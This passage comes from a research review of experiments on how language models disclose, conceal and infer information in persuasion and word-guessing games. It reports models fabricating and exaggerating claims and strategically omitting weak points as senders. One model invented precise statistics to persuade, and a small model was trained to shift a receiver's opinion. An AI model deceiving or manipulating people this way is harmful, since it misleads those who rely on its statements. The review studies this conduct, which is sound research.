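If he tells her everything, her estimates are worth (0.25 + 0.75 + 0.25 + 1) ÷ 4 = 0.56 to him, and his four claims cost 0.20. Leaving out the two weak points saves him 0.10 in costs and raises her estimate of each from 1 to 2. Overstating the reliability is better still, because she cannot check it. Lying about the service record as well benefits him only if the chance that she checks it is below 8%. With these numbers, he does best by saying nothing about the service record and exaggerating the reliability.

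Whether unraveling works depends on the buyer's guess about what the seller left out. If she guessed 0 instead of 2, a seller who never lied would score 0.34 by leaving out the weak points and 0.36 by admitting them. Unraveling would then barely work, because each admission would gain him 0.06 and lose him 0.05.

The researchers measure omission as the total weight of the attributes that a sender leaves out. They call false claims about checkable attributes "fabrication" and false claims about uncheckable ones "exaggeration." Each false claim counts in proportion to the attribute's weight and the claim's distance from the truth. A seller who makes claims only about condition and comfort has an omission score of 0.5. If he claims a 4 for both service record and reliability, he scores 0.19 for fabrication and 0.19 for exaggeration.

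### How five models played

Five models played both roles against one another and themselves, with 90 games per pairing. These are their averages in the 12-attribute games.

| Model | Score as sender | Omission | Fabrication | Exaggeration | How convincing its statements were (0 to 5) | Score as receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 3.8 | 0.36 |
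| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 3.9 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 4.0 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.8 | −0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 1.0 | 0.52 |

Gemini 3 Flash left out the most and persuaded worst. The researchers think its passivity made receivers more pessimistic and sceptical. But GPT-4.1-mini left out just as much and scored higher, so omission can't be the whole explanation. Gemini 3 Flash, acting as the judge, rated its own statements far less convincing than the other models'. It also fabricated as much as any other model while making fewer claims, and a sender caught in a single lie loses its whole persuasion score. In the 24-attribute games, Gemini again left out the most (0.77), but GPT-4.1-mini earned slightly less (0.45 against Gemini's 0.47).

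GPT-4.1-mini never misstated a value at either size. It is also the only one of the five models that doesn't reason at length before it answers. The scores can't show whether it was unwilling to lie or didn't work out that lying about uncheckable attributes carried no penalty.

In the 24-attribute games, every model left out at least half of the total weight, including Grok, which had left out only 8% in the smaller games. Kimi kept fabricating at the same rate, but receivers caught it more often, and Grok overtook it. The researchers report that Grok fabricated about as much as Kimi, but receivers caught it far less often.

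The ranking of the top three senders is uncertain. The three settings differ only in the story and the attribute names, but in the 12-attribute games a different model led in each: Kimi in hiring, Grok in insurance and GPT-5-mini in used cars. Gemini came last in all three. In the larger games, Grok led in every setting.

The researchers also conclude that models which are good at persuading tend to be poor receivers. Kimi and Gemini fit this pattern well. The correlation between sender and receiver scores, averaged over both sizes of game, is about −0.6 for the four reasoning models. Including GPT-4.1-mini changes it to about +0.3, because that model did badly in both roles. Five models are too few to establish whether the pattern holds.

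In the 12-attribute games, all five models estimated the attributes about equally well, with accuracy between 0.83 and 0.86, so "poor receiver" also doesn't mean "gullible" here. They differed in how much they spent on checks, from 0.28 for GPT-5-mini to 1.03 for GPT-4.1-mini, which is why GPT-4.1-mini ended up below zero. Kimi was about as hard to fool as GPT-5-mini but spent more on checks.

The researchers tested this by adding advice to Grok's prompt, based on how often the tournament's most successful receivers had checked each kind of claim and how much they had spent. In the 24-attribute games, Grok's spending on checks fell by 19% and its score rose by 6.5%, with no loss of accuracy. In the smaller games its score rose by only 0.8%. The senders' messages were replays from the tournament, so no sender could take advantage of a receiver that checked less.

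### What receivers made of silence

Unraveling depends on the receiver's "pessimism", which is how far its estimate of an omitted attribute falls below the value it would have expected before reading the message. In the 24-attribute games, pessimism was between −0.02 and 0.00 for Gemini, Kimi and GPT-4.1-mini. On average, these receivers estimated omitted attributes at about the values they would have expected before reading the message, even though senders left out half or more of the total weight.

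That isn't necessarily a mistake, because a sender in MixTalk may omit an attribute when the claim costs too much, and the receiver may be able to infer the attribute from something else. But it makes omission fairly safe for the sender, as it was with the human receivers that Jin, Luca and Martin studied.

The same receivers readily doubted what senders did say. Across the five models, the receiver's final estimate differed from the sender's claim for attributes carrying 41% to 56% of the weight. GPT-5-mini, the most suspicious, also rejected true claims about attributes carrying 22% of the weight. A manager facing such a reporter would do better to leave out the inspector's warning than to deny it.

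### Changing what the receiver can check

The researchers then varied how much the receiver could verify and had one pair of models, Grok as sender and GPT-5-mini as receiver, play again. In the cheap-talk version, the receiver had no tools and the sender could make any claim without penalty. In the disclosure version, the receiver saw the true value of everything the sender chose to disclose.

Without checks, Grok fabricated and exaggerated much more. When the receiver could see the truth of every disclosed fact, Grok almost stopped fabricating and instead disclosed only the attributes that made it look good. The receiver's estimates were most accurate in the disclosure version and least accurate in the cheap-talk version, with ordinary MixTalk in between.

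The cheap-talk result roughly fits the theory, since the sender faces no greater penalty for false claims than for true ones. The theory predicts more firmly that the receiver should ignore claims from a sender that always benefits from a higher estimate. GPT-5-mini did become more suspicious, even of true claims. But it should have kept believing claims about attributes where the sender also benefited from an accurate estimate, and the results don't separate the two kinds of attributes.

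The way fabrication is measured may also explain part of the rise. The measure sums over all the claims a sender makes, and claims were free in this version, so a sender that made more of them could score higher without becoming more willing to lie about a given attribute.

The disclosure result fits the theory less well, because Grok held back its weak points and disclosure did not unravel. Some omission is reasonable if claims still cost something, as they do in ordinary MixTalk and in Verrecchia's model. The receiver's behaviour is harder to explain. GPT-5-mini was most pessimistic about omitted attributes in the cheap-talk version and least pessimistic in the disclosure version. Theory predicts the reverse order, because silence is most damning when proof is easy. Grok could leave out its weak points because GPT-5-mini didn't penalize the omissions.

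People also depart from the theory, but in a different direction. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which human senders told receivers more than cheap-talk theory predicts, and receivers trusted messages too much even though they knew what the sender wanted. When no claims could be checked, Grok lied more and GPT-5-mini trusted less. This comparison used only one pair of models, and different lies might have worked on a more trusting receiver.

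### Persuasion without private facts

Cheng and You measure persuasion by how much a receiver's opinion changes. The sender argues for a claim on a controversial subject, such as that seat-belt laws exist mainly to raise money from fines. The receiver rates its support for the claim from 1 to 7, gives its opinion and asks a question. The sender replies, and the receiver rates the claim again. Conversations last one or three rounds. The claims come from four collections of human arguments, including the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView.

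| Sender | Average gain after one round | Average gain after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02 | 0.23 |

The receiver was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. Larger senders did better, and three rounds achieved far more than three times as much as one. When Cheng and You replaced the receiver with Mistral-7B, DeepSeek-R1's gain after three rounds rose from 1.27 to 1.81. Even the tiny Llama-3.2-3B moved Mistral by 1.34 points, more than DeepSeek-R1 had moved Llama-3.1-8B. The gain therefore depends on the receiver at least as much as on the sender.

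Cheng and You also trained Llama-3.2-3B on about 2,700 examples, rewarding it whenever the receiver moved towards the claim. After three rounds against Llama-3.1-8B, the receiver used in training, its gain rose from 0.21 to 0.38. Against Mistral, which was not used in training, the gain rose from 1.34 to as much as 1.67, and against Qwen it rose only from 0.80 to 0.87. The training therefore taught it more than how to exploit one receiver's weaknesses.

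Gains this large are hard to reconcile with Cheng and You's description of the receiver as approximately rational, updating its beliefs by Bayes' rule. In the prosecutor example, the judge ends up 50% sure of guilt in 60 cases and certain of innocence in the other 40, so her average belief is still 30%. Persuasion can change how often she convicts but not her average belief. If a receiver's score tracks how likely it thinks the claim is, a rational receiver's average score could rise by at most one point, and only because scores are whole numbers. DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.27 points. It seems more likely that Llama-3.1-8B, the receiver, gives way to a persistent speaker than that it was too doubtful of the claims to begin with.

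To check whether the receiver was plausible, Cheng and You asked 45 people to assess conversations between DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.1-8B. Across 149 assessments, people judged that the receiver had moved in a reasonable direction 77% of the time after the first round and 85% after the third. They rated the reasonableness of the size of the change at about 5 out of 7. But each person saw only a few conversations, and a single change of opinion can seem sensible even if the receiver nearly always drifts towards whatever the sender wants. The study also didn't test whether DeepSeek-R1 could persuade the participants.

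Theory predicts the largest gains when the receiver starts out undecided, because doubters are hard to persuade and believers are already mostly persuaded. Cheng and You found larger gains at medium to high initial confidence, which matches the prediction for doubters but not for believers.

The main limitation for studying disclosure is that the sender has no private facts to withhold. Its prompt describes it as knowing the truth or having information about it, but gives it only a claim to defend. It can still invent evidence, because the receiver can't check it. In one sample conversation, the receiver asked for data and DeepSeek-R1 replied with exact percentages about sentencing and evictions. The score doesn't depend on whether those figures are real.

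Cheng and You's evidence that models time their disclosures is also indirect. They measured how similar a sender's messages were and found that larger models' messages became less alike as a conversation went on. A model that reveals facts strategically would produce this pattern, but so would one that answers a different question each time.

### A listener who can set terms

In the standard theory, the prosecutor chooses his investigation first and the judge can only respond, so the prosecutor takes the whole gain. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Information Bargaining*, argue that this confuses the advantage of knowing more with the advantage of moving first. If the two will meet again, the judge can make demands of her own.

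The payoffs in these experiments match the example of a professor who recommends students to an employer. One student in three is strong. The professor recommends every strong student and a share x of the weak ones, and gains 1 for each student hired. The employer gains 1 for a strong hire and loses 1 for a weak one. If the employer hires every recommended student, the professor gets (1 + 2x)/3 per student and the employer gets (1 − 2x)/3. Each gets ⅓ at x = 0, while at x = ½ the professor gets ⅔ and the employer gets nothing.

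An employer who hires only once accepts x = ½, since she does no worse than if she ignored the professor. If she hires every year, she can refuse to read his letters until he becomes more honest, and he gains nothing from them in the meantime.

Lin and colleagues tested five models on 87 versions of bargaining and persuasion games, 62 of which have known solutions. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 came close to those solutions, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.85. The other three had correlations of only 0.28 to 0.49, so Lin and colleagues did not use them for the games without known solutions.

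When o3 played both sides of long persuasion games in which one side always made the proposals, that side got 0.66 on average, almost the maximum of ⅔. When the two sides took turns proposing, the side whose terms won got 0.49 on average, compared with 0.40 in an ordinary bargaining game. The 12 persuasion results had a standard deviation of 0.17, as expected if about half of the runs ended in an equal split and the other half gave one side everything. The ability to make counter-offers thus helped but did not reliably produce a fair deal.

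Lin and colleagues' results are better evidence about the theory than about how models behave as sources of information, because the study used models as solvers and prompted them to be rational and self-interested. The results show that some models can work out how much of the truth a listener could demand, but not that a model would bargain this way over a secret it had found in its own context.

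### Wording that changes what facts mean

A sender can also shape beliefs without changing which facts it reveals. In the model of Dütting and colleagues, framing, such as a company's slogan, affects what the listener believes before receiving any specific information.

The prosecutor example shows how framing and disclosure combine. Suppose a speech about rising crime leaves the judge thinking that 40% of defendants are guilty, when the true figure is 30%. The prosecutor can then order an investigation that incriminates two thirds of the innocent defendants instead of three sevenths. The judge still believes that half of the incriminated defendants are guilty, so she convicts all of them, 77 out of 100 defendants instead of 60. Only 39% of those convicted are actually guilty.

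Framing is risky if the sender can't adjust the rest of his plan. If the prosecutor's speech backfires and leaves the judge 29% sure of guilt, and he can't change the investigation he had planned, even an incriminating result will leave her slightly less than half sure, and she will convict nobody. Dütting and colleagues prove that a sender's payoff can change abruptly in this way when the disclosure rule is fixed, but changes smoothly when he can choose the rule and the wording together.

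The experiment concerns a fictional clothing brand that wants to attract fashionable customers. A conventional program works out which products to discount, and the discounts are the signal. Language models write the slogan and product description, estimate what customers would believe after reading them, then check the text for accuracy and revise it. The models started from text that a real outdoor brand uses. Both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 improved it, and Claude improved it more.

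The scores depend on the models' guesses about customers, so Dütting and colleagues compared those guesses with answers from 55 people. Participants chose which of two descriptions, such as "chic and durable", a target customer would think more likely to fit the products. GPT-5.2's guesses were close to the participants' answers. Claude's were further off but ranked the possibilities in the same order. The comparison covered only the starting text, not the rewritten versions, so the improvement is still a model's estimate.

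The plant manager could give the reporter the same four facts in a tone that leads her to expect either a badly run plant or an unlucky one, and that expectation would affect how she interprets his silence about the inspector.

### Are the models being strategic?

The best evidence that these models disclose strategically is that Grok lied when lying carried no penalty and switched to omitting information when the receiver could detect lies. A model with a fixed habit of exaggerating or giving short answers would not have changed its behaviour this way. But scores alone can't show that a model meets Shi and colleagues' stricter standard, which concerns its reasons for misleading.

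MixTalk's instructions to the sender list the payoffs, but they also tell it to communicate persuasively and to "give plausible real-world reasons", such as privacy, for omissions. A model that leaves out a poor service record and blames a lost folder is partly following instructions. All five models had the same instructions, so the prompt doesn't explain the differences between them, but it may well increase omission overall, as instructions to deceive did in Luikham's experiment.

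Some instructions have little effect. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, a prompt to act strategically made trading agents withhold less than one extra word on average. A useful test would be to run MixTalk with a prompt that states only the payoffs.

Models may also recognise the games. The prosecutor, the professor's recommendations and the splitting of a sum of money are standard textbook examples, so a model that gives the right answer may be recalling it. Cheng and You also tell the receiver in the prompt that it is a Bayesian decision-maker in a persuasion game. This is less of a problem for MixTalk, because its weights and costs are arbitrary, but a model could still rely on general knowledge of how sellers talk. Researchers could distinguish strategic reasoning from imitation by sometimes rewarding the car's owner for a low estimate, as if he were paying tax on its value.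 A strategic sender would then play the car down, while a model imitating a salesman would still praise it.

All five models tested in MixTalk date from 2025, and most are small or fast versions. More capable models might conceal more skilfully or infer more from what others leave out. The receiver's score was much higher with the reasoning models than with GPT-4.1-mini, which suggests that the improvement in inference could be large, though most of the difference came from spending less on checks.

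MixTalk also has no questions. The sender writes one message, and the receiver can check its claims but can't ask about omissions, so the buyer can't ask about a service record that the message doesn't mention. Cheng and You's receivers do ask questions, but their senders have nothing to hide. A small change to MixTalk would combine questions with a reason to hide information. The receiver could ask about a few of the omitted attributes, and the sender could answer, decline, evade or lie. If answering were free, the cost of a claim would no longer explain a sender's silence, and its choice would be much closer to the one the plant manager makes when the reporter asks whether anyone inspected the valve.

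## Word-guessing games: keeping and extracting a secret

It is hard to tell how much a listener learns from a hint. If the plant manager remarks that the control room was awfully quiet, the reporter may work out that the alarm was off, or she may not, but a count of disclosed facts is zero either way. Word-guessing games make hints easier to measure because there is only one secret and the researcher knows which other words it could have been. The researcher can show a hint to a player who doesn't know the secret and compare how often the player guesses it with how often he would by chance.

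### A game that punishes both silence and clarity

Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2025), in *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, had language models play The Chameleon, a party game. Karabag and colleagues presented a short version, with GPT-5 among the players, at the AAMAS conference in 2026. Their game has four players and works as follows:

1. Everyone sees a category and 16 words. Three players, the informed ones, know which word is the secret. The fourth, the chameleon, doesn't, and the informed players don't know who the chameleon is.
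2. In random order, each player says one word related to the secret.
3. Everyone votes at once on who the chameleon is.
4. If the vote falls on somebody else, the chameleon wins. If the players catch it, it may guess the secret, and it wins if the guess is right.

In one round, the category was historical periods and the secret was the industrial revolution. The first player said "Factory" and the second said "Steam". GPT-4.1, which knew the secret and spoke third, said "Textiles", and the fourth player said "Coal". GPT-4.1 then voted for the second player. One of the other three was the chameleon, but all their words fit the secret. The other 15 periods included the Renaissance and the Bronze Age, and few of them remain plausible after "Factory". A chameleon who spoke later could therefore easily blend in and would also know what to guess if caught.

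An informed player's best clue is one that the other informed players recognise and the chameleon can't decode. In the simplest strategy, the informed players don't try to recognise each other. They agree to say the same word whatever the secret is, and always vote for whoever spoke first. They catch the chameleon a quarter of the time, and it then has a 1 in 16 chance of guessing the secret, so they win ¼ × 15/16, or 23%, of games. Karabag and colleagues show that clues that depend only slightly on the secret can't do much better, because the chameleon can imitate them.

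Clear clues have the opposite problem. Several together can reveal the secret even when no single one does. Suppose each clue fits the secret and, by chance, a quarter of the other 15 words. The chameleon would guess correctly about 25% of the time after one clue, 64% after two, and 89% after three. Karabag and colleagues prove that if informed players use clearly different clues for different secrets, and ignore what others have said, their chance of winning falls exponentially as the number of players grows.

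A strategy between these extremes does better. For simplicity, suppose there are 15 words and players name lists instead of single words. The first player names 12 words that include the secret, the second cuts the list to 9, the third to 6 and the fourth to 3. The chameleon has to cut three words without knowing which one to keep, so it drops the secret with probability 1/5 if it speaks first, 1/4 if second, 1/3 if third and 1/2 if last. If the secret disappears from a list, the remaining informed players say nothing useful, and everyone votes for the player who dropped it. If it never disappears, they vote for the first player. The informed players catch the chameleon in 52% of games. A caught chameleon has to guess among three words, so the informed players win 35% of games.

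With N players, this strategy wins with probability at least (ln(N + 1) + 0.4)/N, reduced by the chance of a lucky guess. This is on the order of log N/N, whereas the empty word wins about 1/N of the time. Both strategies assume that the informed players have agreed on a plan, which the models could not do, and ordinary words are less precise than lists. The 35% is therefore too high a standard for the models, but it seems fair to expect them to come close to 23%.

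### How the models played

They didn't come close. In the table, the same model plays all four seats, and each row covers about 100 games or slightly fewer.

| Model | Informed players caught the chameleon | Caught chameleon guessed the word | Informed players won |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58% | 96% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 91% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 92% | 4% |
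| Llama 3.1 70B | 44% | 86% | 6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 38% | 71% | 11% |
| Empty word, in theory | 25% | 6% | 23% |

The informed players recognised one another fairly well, but their clues revealed the secret to the chameleon. When GPT-5 played the chameleon, each of the other models won between 1% and 6% of games against it. Karabag and colleagues conclude that language models may reveal too much to agents whose identity they don't know.

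The chameleon was the same model as the other players and shared their associations, but this doesn't fully explain why it did so well. Karabag and colleagues also guessed the secret with a simple formula, based on how often web pages contain both the clue and each candidate word. With a single clue from GPT-4o, the formula had about a 40% chance of being right, compared with 6% by luck. A GPT-4.1 chameleon that heard only the first clue was right about 85% of the time, and hearing all three raised this only to about 95%.

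Later clues revealed less than the first. When the chameleon heard the third informed player's clue without the earlier ones, it guessed noticeably worse. Karabag and colleagues suggest that later speakers may notice that the others have said too much and become more careful. It is also possible that the first speaker has taken the most obvious word.

### Telling the models to be cryptic

Karabag and colleagues then told the informed players how revealing to be, on a scale from 1 (very cryptic) to 10. At level 1, a caught chameleon's success rate fell from 86% to 68% against Llama and from 71% to 68% against Qwen. But Llama's players also caught the chameleon only 22% of the time, down from 44%, because they too had more trouble recognising one another's clues. Llama's wins rose from 6% to 7% and Qwen's from 11% to 13%, but these increases could easily be due to chance.

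The instruction did change the models' internal activity, which shifted along a single direction as the requested level changed. Without any instruction, Llama's activity matched a level of about 6. Karabag and colleagues then steered the models by shifting their activity further along this direction, which made them more cryptic than the instruction had. Llama's clues for "pizza" went from "Cheese", "Italy" and "Oven" to "herb", "mushroom" and "yeast". The caught chameleon's success fell to 48% against Llama and 56% against Qwen, and the informed players won 11% and 18% of games, respectively. These win rates were an improvement but still below 23%, and against a GPT-5 chameleon the steered Qwen players won only 3%.

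This seems to conflict with the experiment by Taraz and colleagues, whose agents almost always obeyed a strong instruction to keep a private matter secret. But those agents could leave the secret out entirely, while a Chameleon player has to say something that depends on it. Avoiding a subject is probably much easier than hinting at it to the right people. Karabag and colleagues also gave the instruction to be cryptic in a single sentence and tested it on only two open models, so a longer explanation or a newer model might do better.

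### Explaining a suspicion gives the word away

*SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) includes the players' discussion before the vote, which Karabag and colleagues left out of their version of the party game. It runs ten models on 22 social games, including The Chameleon and Spyfall, in which the secret is a location.

Five of the ten models sometimes gave the secret word itself as their clue. The smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, did so in every game. In one of them, the secret was "sleet" and all four informed players gave it as their clue. Larger models avoided this mistake, but many revealed the word later, in the discussion. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o never gave the word as a clue, but GPT-5-mini named it in the discussion in 70% of its games and GPT-4o in 96%. In one game, the clues were "scrum", "tackle", "ruck" and "lineout", and a GPT-5-mini player then told everyone that all four pointed to rugby.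 The players were trying to justify their suspicions, and the easiest way was to show how each clue fit the word.

After someone had named the word, a caught chameleon guessed it in 63% of games, compared with 15% when nobody had. The 15% is far below the rates in the first study, but the two studies' figures aren't comparable because He and colleagues used different models, several of them very small. They also point out a weakness in their prompt, which lists the chameleon among the players in the discussion but doesn't warn the others that the chameleon reads their messages. A warning might reduce the leaks a good deal, although players who considered who could read their messages wouldn't need one.

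Models that kept the secret out of their clues also tended to do better on FANToM, which tests reasoning about what characters in a conversation know, and on PrivacyLens, which tests whether models recognise inappropriate disclosure. Across the ten models, the rank correlations were 0.85 for FANToM and 0.76 for PrivacyLens, compared with between 0.34 and 0.51 for two tests of general knowledge and reasoning. The difference suggests that keeping a secret depends partly on tracking who knows what, but ten models are too few to place much weight on it.

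The plant manager could make the same mistake as the rugby player. If the reporter asks why he won't discuss the control room and he replies that his lawyers are worried about the supervisor, he gives away most of what he was trying to keep secret.

### One message for two readers

A player who loses a full game may have hinted badly, voted badly or had unlucky partners. *SNEAK* (Avsian and Heck, 2026) tests hinting alone. A model sees a category, up to 12 words and the secret, and writes one message of one to five words. Other models then read the message as either an ally or an observer. The ally knows the secret and has to pick the message out from six options, where the other five are general words about the category. The observer doesn't know the secret and has to guess it from the word list.

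Suppose the secret is "cocktail" and the message is "combination". The ally sees the message beside "potable", "drinkable", "alcohol", "beverage" and "drink", and should have little trouble guessing the secret. The observer sees the message and a list that includes "beer", "gin", "cider" and "cocktail".

If the ally gives the right message a probability a, and the observer gives the secret a probability c, the scores are:

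utility = (a − 1/6) ÷ (5/6)

leakage = (c − 1/12) ÷ (11/12)

score = utility × (1 − leakage)

Utility and leakage are 0 for guessing at or below chance and 1 for perfect guessing. If a is 90% and c is 45%, utility is 0.88, leakage is 0.40 and the score is 0.53. A message that reveals everything to the observer scores 0, however useful it is to the ally.

Avsian and Heck made 1,394 tasks from 117 categories and averaged the results over three models that played the ally and the observer. The table shows results for some of the nine models they tested, along with two simple rules and a group of people.

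| Who wrote the message | Utility | Leakage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (best of three) | 91 | 34 | 59 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 92 | 59 | 35 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 95 | 67 | 29 |
| Rule: a synonym for the category | 31 | 8 | 28 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99 | 75 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88 | 69 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63 | 50 | 21 |
| Rule: a synonym for the secret | 76 | 71 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 12 | 10 |

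Seven of the nine models scored below the rule that just rewords the category, much as the Chameleon players did worse than the empty word. Most of the models gave the ally enough information but gave the observer too much. One model's clue for "dog" was "Fetch", which made the observers almost certain of the answer. The clue "Salty" for "ocean" did better because the list also included "sea".

Gemini 3.1 Pro's low figures are close to those for a randomly chosen word, so they are probably not due to bad strategy alone. Replies in the wrong format might explain them. GPT-5.4's figures also look doubtful. When Avsian and Heck replaced the five other messages, its leakage rose from 50 to 69, although the observer never sees those messages. Its score was about 21 both times, so the comparison with other models barely changes.

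Asking GPT-5.4 to reason before writing raised its score by less than one point. Some other models gained more from a two-step method, in which the model writes a message about the secret and then writes a new one based on the first, making the hint more indirect. This method cut Gemma's leakage from 59 to 26 and its utility from 92 to 63, but raised its score from 35 to 41.

### Are people better at it?

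People scored 59, far better than any model, but the comparison favours them in three ways. Avsian and Heck tested people on only 117 tasks, one for each category. They had three people write a message for each task and counted only the best one, while each model had a single try. The instructions also differed. People were told to make the secret hard for an outsider to guess and to avoid naming its most distinctive feature. The models' prompt told them to "strongly hint at the secret word" and to think about what uniquely characterises it, so a model that follows the prompt faithfully will write a revealing clue such as "Fetch".

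Counting the best of three attempts could have a large effect. On a stricter measure, where a message succeeds only if the ally's top choice is right and the observer's is wrong, people's best messages succeeded 55% of the time. If the three attempts at each word had succeeded or failed independently, a success rate of 23% per person would be enough to produce that result. The models ranged from 10% to 34%. Some words are easier to hint at than others, so the attempts weren't independent and a typical person probably did better than 23%. It is unclear how much better people are than the models, or whether they would still be better with the same instructions and one try each.

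The simulated observers are a reasonable but imperfect substitute for human ones. In a separate check, individual people who read a message guessed the secret correctly 45% of the time, and the most common guess among five people was right 68% of the time. The models' top guess matched the people's most common guess for two thirds of the messages.

### Extracting a secret by asking

Nobody questions the holder of the secret in these games, but *AIDG* (Sakhawat, Sadab and Shahriar, 2026) adds a questioner. Six models, from the 8-billion-parameter Granite to GPT-5, played 439 games against one another, taking turns as the holder of a secret and the seeker trying to extract it.

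In the first type of game, the secret is a short statement such as "The alarm code ends with 42" or "The chair is broken". The holder may be vague or change the subject but may not lie. In half of these games the seeker knows nothing about the secret. In the other half it already knows the secret and has to get the holder to confirm it. A judge model decides whether the holder has revealed anything. In the second type, the secret is one of 100 everyday objects, the holder may answer only "yes", "no" or "maybe", and the seeker can ask about 15 questions before it must guess.

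Holders won 86.6% of all games. Sakhawat and colleagues also rated each model separately in each role with the Elo system used in chess. On average, models rated 350 points higher as holders than as seekers in the first type of game and 162 points higher in the second, or 256 overall. A 256-point gap implies that an average seeker should beat an average holder about 19% of the time.

Sakhawat and colleagues attribute this to ability, with models better at containing information than at extracting it, but the rules could produce the same result. A seeker starts with no information and has about ten turns to find one arbitrary fact, while a holder can win by giving dull answers. Holders' ratings were also almost identical, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points compared with 53 for seekers, and the tiny Granite model held secrets as well as GPT-5, which is consistent with a role that takes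 little skill. Comparing the models with people in both roles would show whether the seekers were really weak.

The second type of game is even less useful for studying concealment, because the holder must answer truthfully and has almost no choice about what to reveal. Seekers lost 41% of these games by breaking a rule, usually by naming an object before they were ready to make their final guess. They won 25% of the remaining games. Seven well-chosen yes-or-no questions can in principle distinguish 100 objects, so some seekers were poor at searching as well as at following rules. Qwen3-235B never broke the rule and won 28% of its games as seeker, while Llama-4 Maverick and Granite broke it in 72% of theirs and won 4%.

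The most useful result for interviews is that, in the first game, seekers who already knew the secret got it confirmed in 21.9% of games, while those who knew nothing succeeded in 3.5%. Sakhawat and colleagues describe confirmation as 7.75 times as effective, but that figure is a ratio of odds, and the success rate was about six times as high. When a question already contains the secret, a holder who may not lie has difficulty hiding it, since a vague reply to "So the alarm code ends with 42?" sounds like a yes. The finding fits the human studies in which people disclosed more when a question presumed a problem. But seekers who got confirmation learned nothing new, so a reporter using this approach would get only a quotable admission.

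### Planning for the hardest secret

In *Game of Thought*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) try to improve the questioner in a version of Twenty Questions where the opponent picks the secret that will take longest to find. The questioner asks yes-or-no questions until only one possibility remains, and tries to keep the longest search as short as possible.

A questioner who asks questions in a predictable order makes it easier for the opponent to choose a secret that is hard to find. In a small example, the opponent chooses Oppenheimer (which counts as both a person and a film), Alan Turing or the film *A Beautiful Mind*, and the questioner can ask whether the secret is related to codes, whether it is a film and whether it is a person. Each question gets a "no" for exactly one of the three. If the questioner always starts with codes, the opponent avoids Oppenheimer, and the search always takes two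 questions. If she picks her first question at random, she has a one in three chance of identifying the secret with one question, so the average falls to 5/3 questions whatever the opponent chose.

Choosing the best mixture of questions means finding an equilibrium between the two players' strategies. The full game is too big for that, because a model would have to propose questions and sort the possible secrets at every point. Cui and colleagues approximate the equilibrium one question at a time:

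1. A language model proposes three questions and sorts the remaining secrets by their answers to each.
2. It repeats this for each possible answer, looking three questions ahead.
3. The software estimates how many more questions each branch would need. It takes the number of times the remaining list must be halved to leave one item, which is optimistic.
4. A standard game-solving program, of the kind used for poker, works out how often to ask each of the three questions.
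5. The software picks one at random with those frequencies, gets the answer and starts again.

Cui and colleagues compared this method with Uncertainty of Thought, an earlier method that also looks ahead but treats every secret as equally likely, and with a model that chose its questions freely. They ran each method on every possible secret and recorded each method's longest search. These are the results with GPT-4.1.

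| What the questioner had to identify | Game of Thought | Uncertainty of Thought | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 136 common items | 10.2 | 11 | 13.8 |
| One of 100 diseases | 12.2 | 13 | 16.8 |
| One of 59 car faults | 7.9 | 9 | 12.7 |
| One of 25 cat and dog breeds | 7.4 | 9 | 7.8 |

Most of the gain over the model alone comes from looking ahead, which the earlier method also does. Planning for the worst case saves about one more question. It helps more when some secrets matter more than others, for instance when finding a dangerous disease late is worse than finding a mild one late. In those tests it reduced the worst weighted cost by 16% to 34% compared with the earlier method. When the opponent wasn't choosing the hardest secret, the two methods did about equally well on average.

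Halving the list with each question would identify one of 100 diseases in seven questions, but all the methods needed more. Natural questions rarely split a list evenly. The planner also depends on the questions that the model proposes. In one test, a single breed was worth 100 times as much as any other, so the best first question was to ask about that breed directly. The planner asked it first when Cui and colleagues added it to the list, but did much worse when it had to rely on the model's own suggestions.

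Most importantly, the opponent can choose a hard secret but must answer every question truthfully. A reporter who used this method on the plant manager would plan her questions well but have no way to handle a refusal to answer.

### From one word to six facts

Word-guessing games aren't good evidence about which facts a source would withhold. The plant manager has six facts and would happily share four of them, but someone holding a one-word secret can only choose how specific to make a hint. A model that hints badly in The Chameleon might still be good at telling the reporter about the fire brigade and leaving out the inspector.

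These games are better evidence about a problem with partial disclosure. A source who wants the reporter to believe he is being open has to tell her something, and she may be able to work out the rest from it. If the manager says, "We're changing who has access to the alarm controls at night," he sounds cooperative, but she can probably guess what happened. The Chameleon players faced the same kind of conflict, and they usually gave away too much. Simulated patients also overshared, but they often had no instruction to hold anything back, whereas the Chameleon players were in a game they would lose if the secret came out.

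*AIDG* leaves out that conflict because its holders are not penalized for being vague. Vagueness would hurt the manager, since a reporter who gets only dull answers may print that he refused to explain the accident. If holders lost points whenever the seeker became suspicious, they would have to say more, and I expect they would keep fewer secrets.

Guessing games can also exaggerate how much a hint reveals. "Factory" gives away the industrial revolution when there are only 16 periods to choose from, but the reporter has no list of 16 possible causes. She has to think of the alarm herself before she can learn anything from the manager's remark about a quiet control room. This may partly explain why chameleons usually guessed the word from a list, while *AIDG* seekers rarely found a secret without one.

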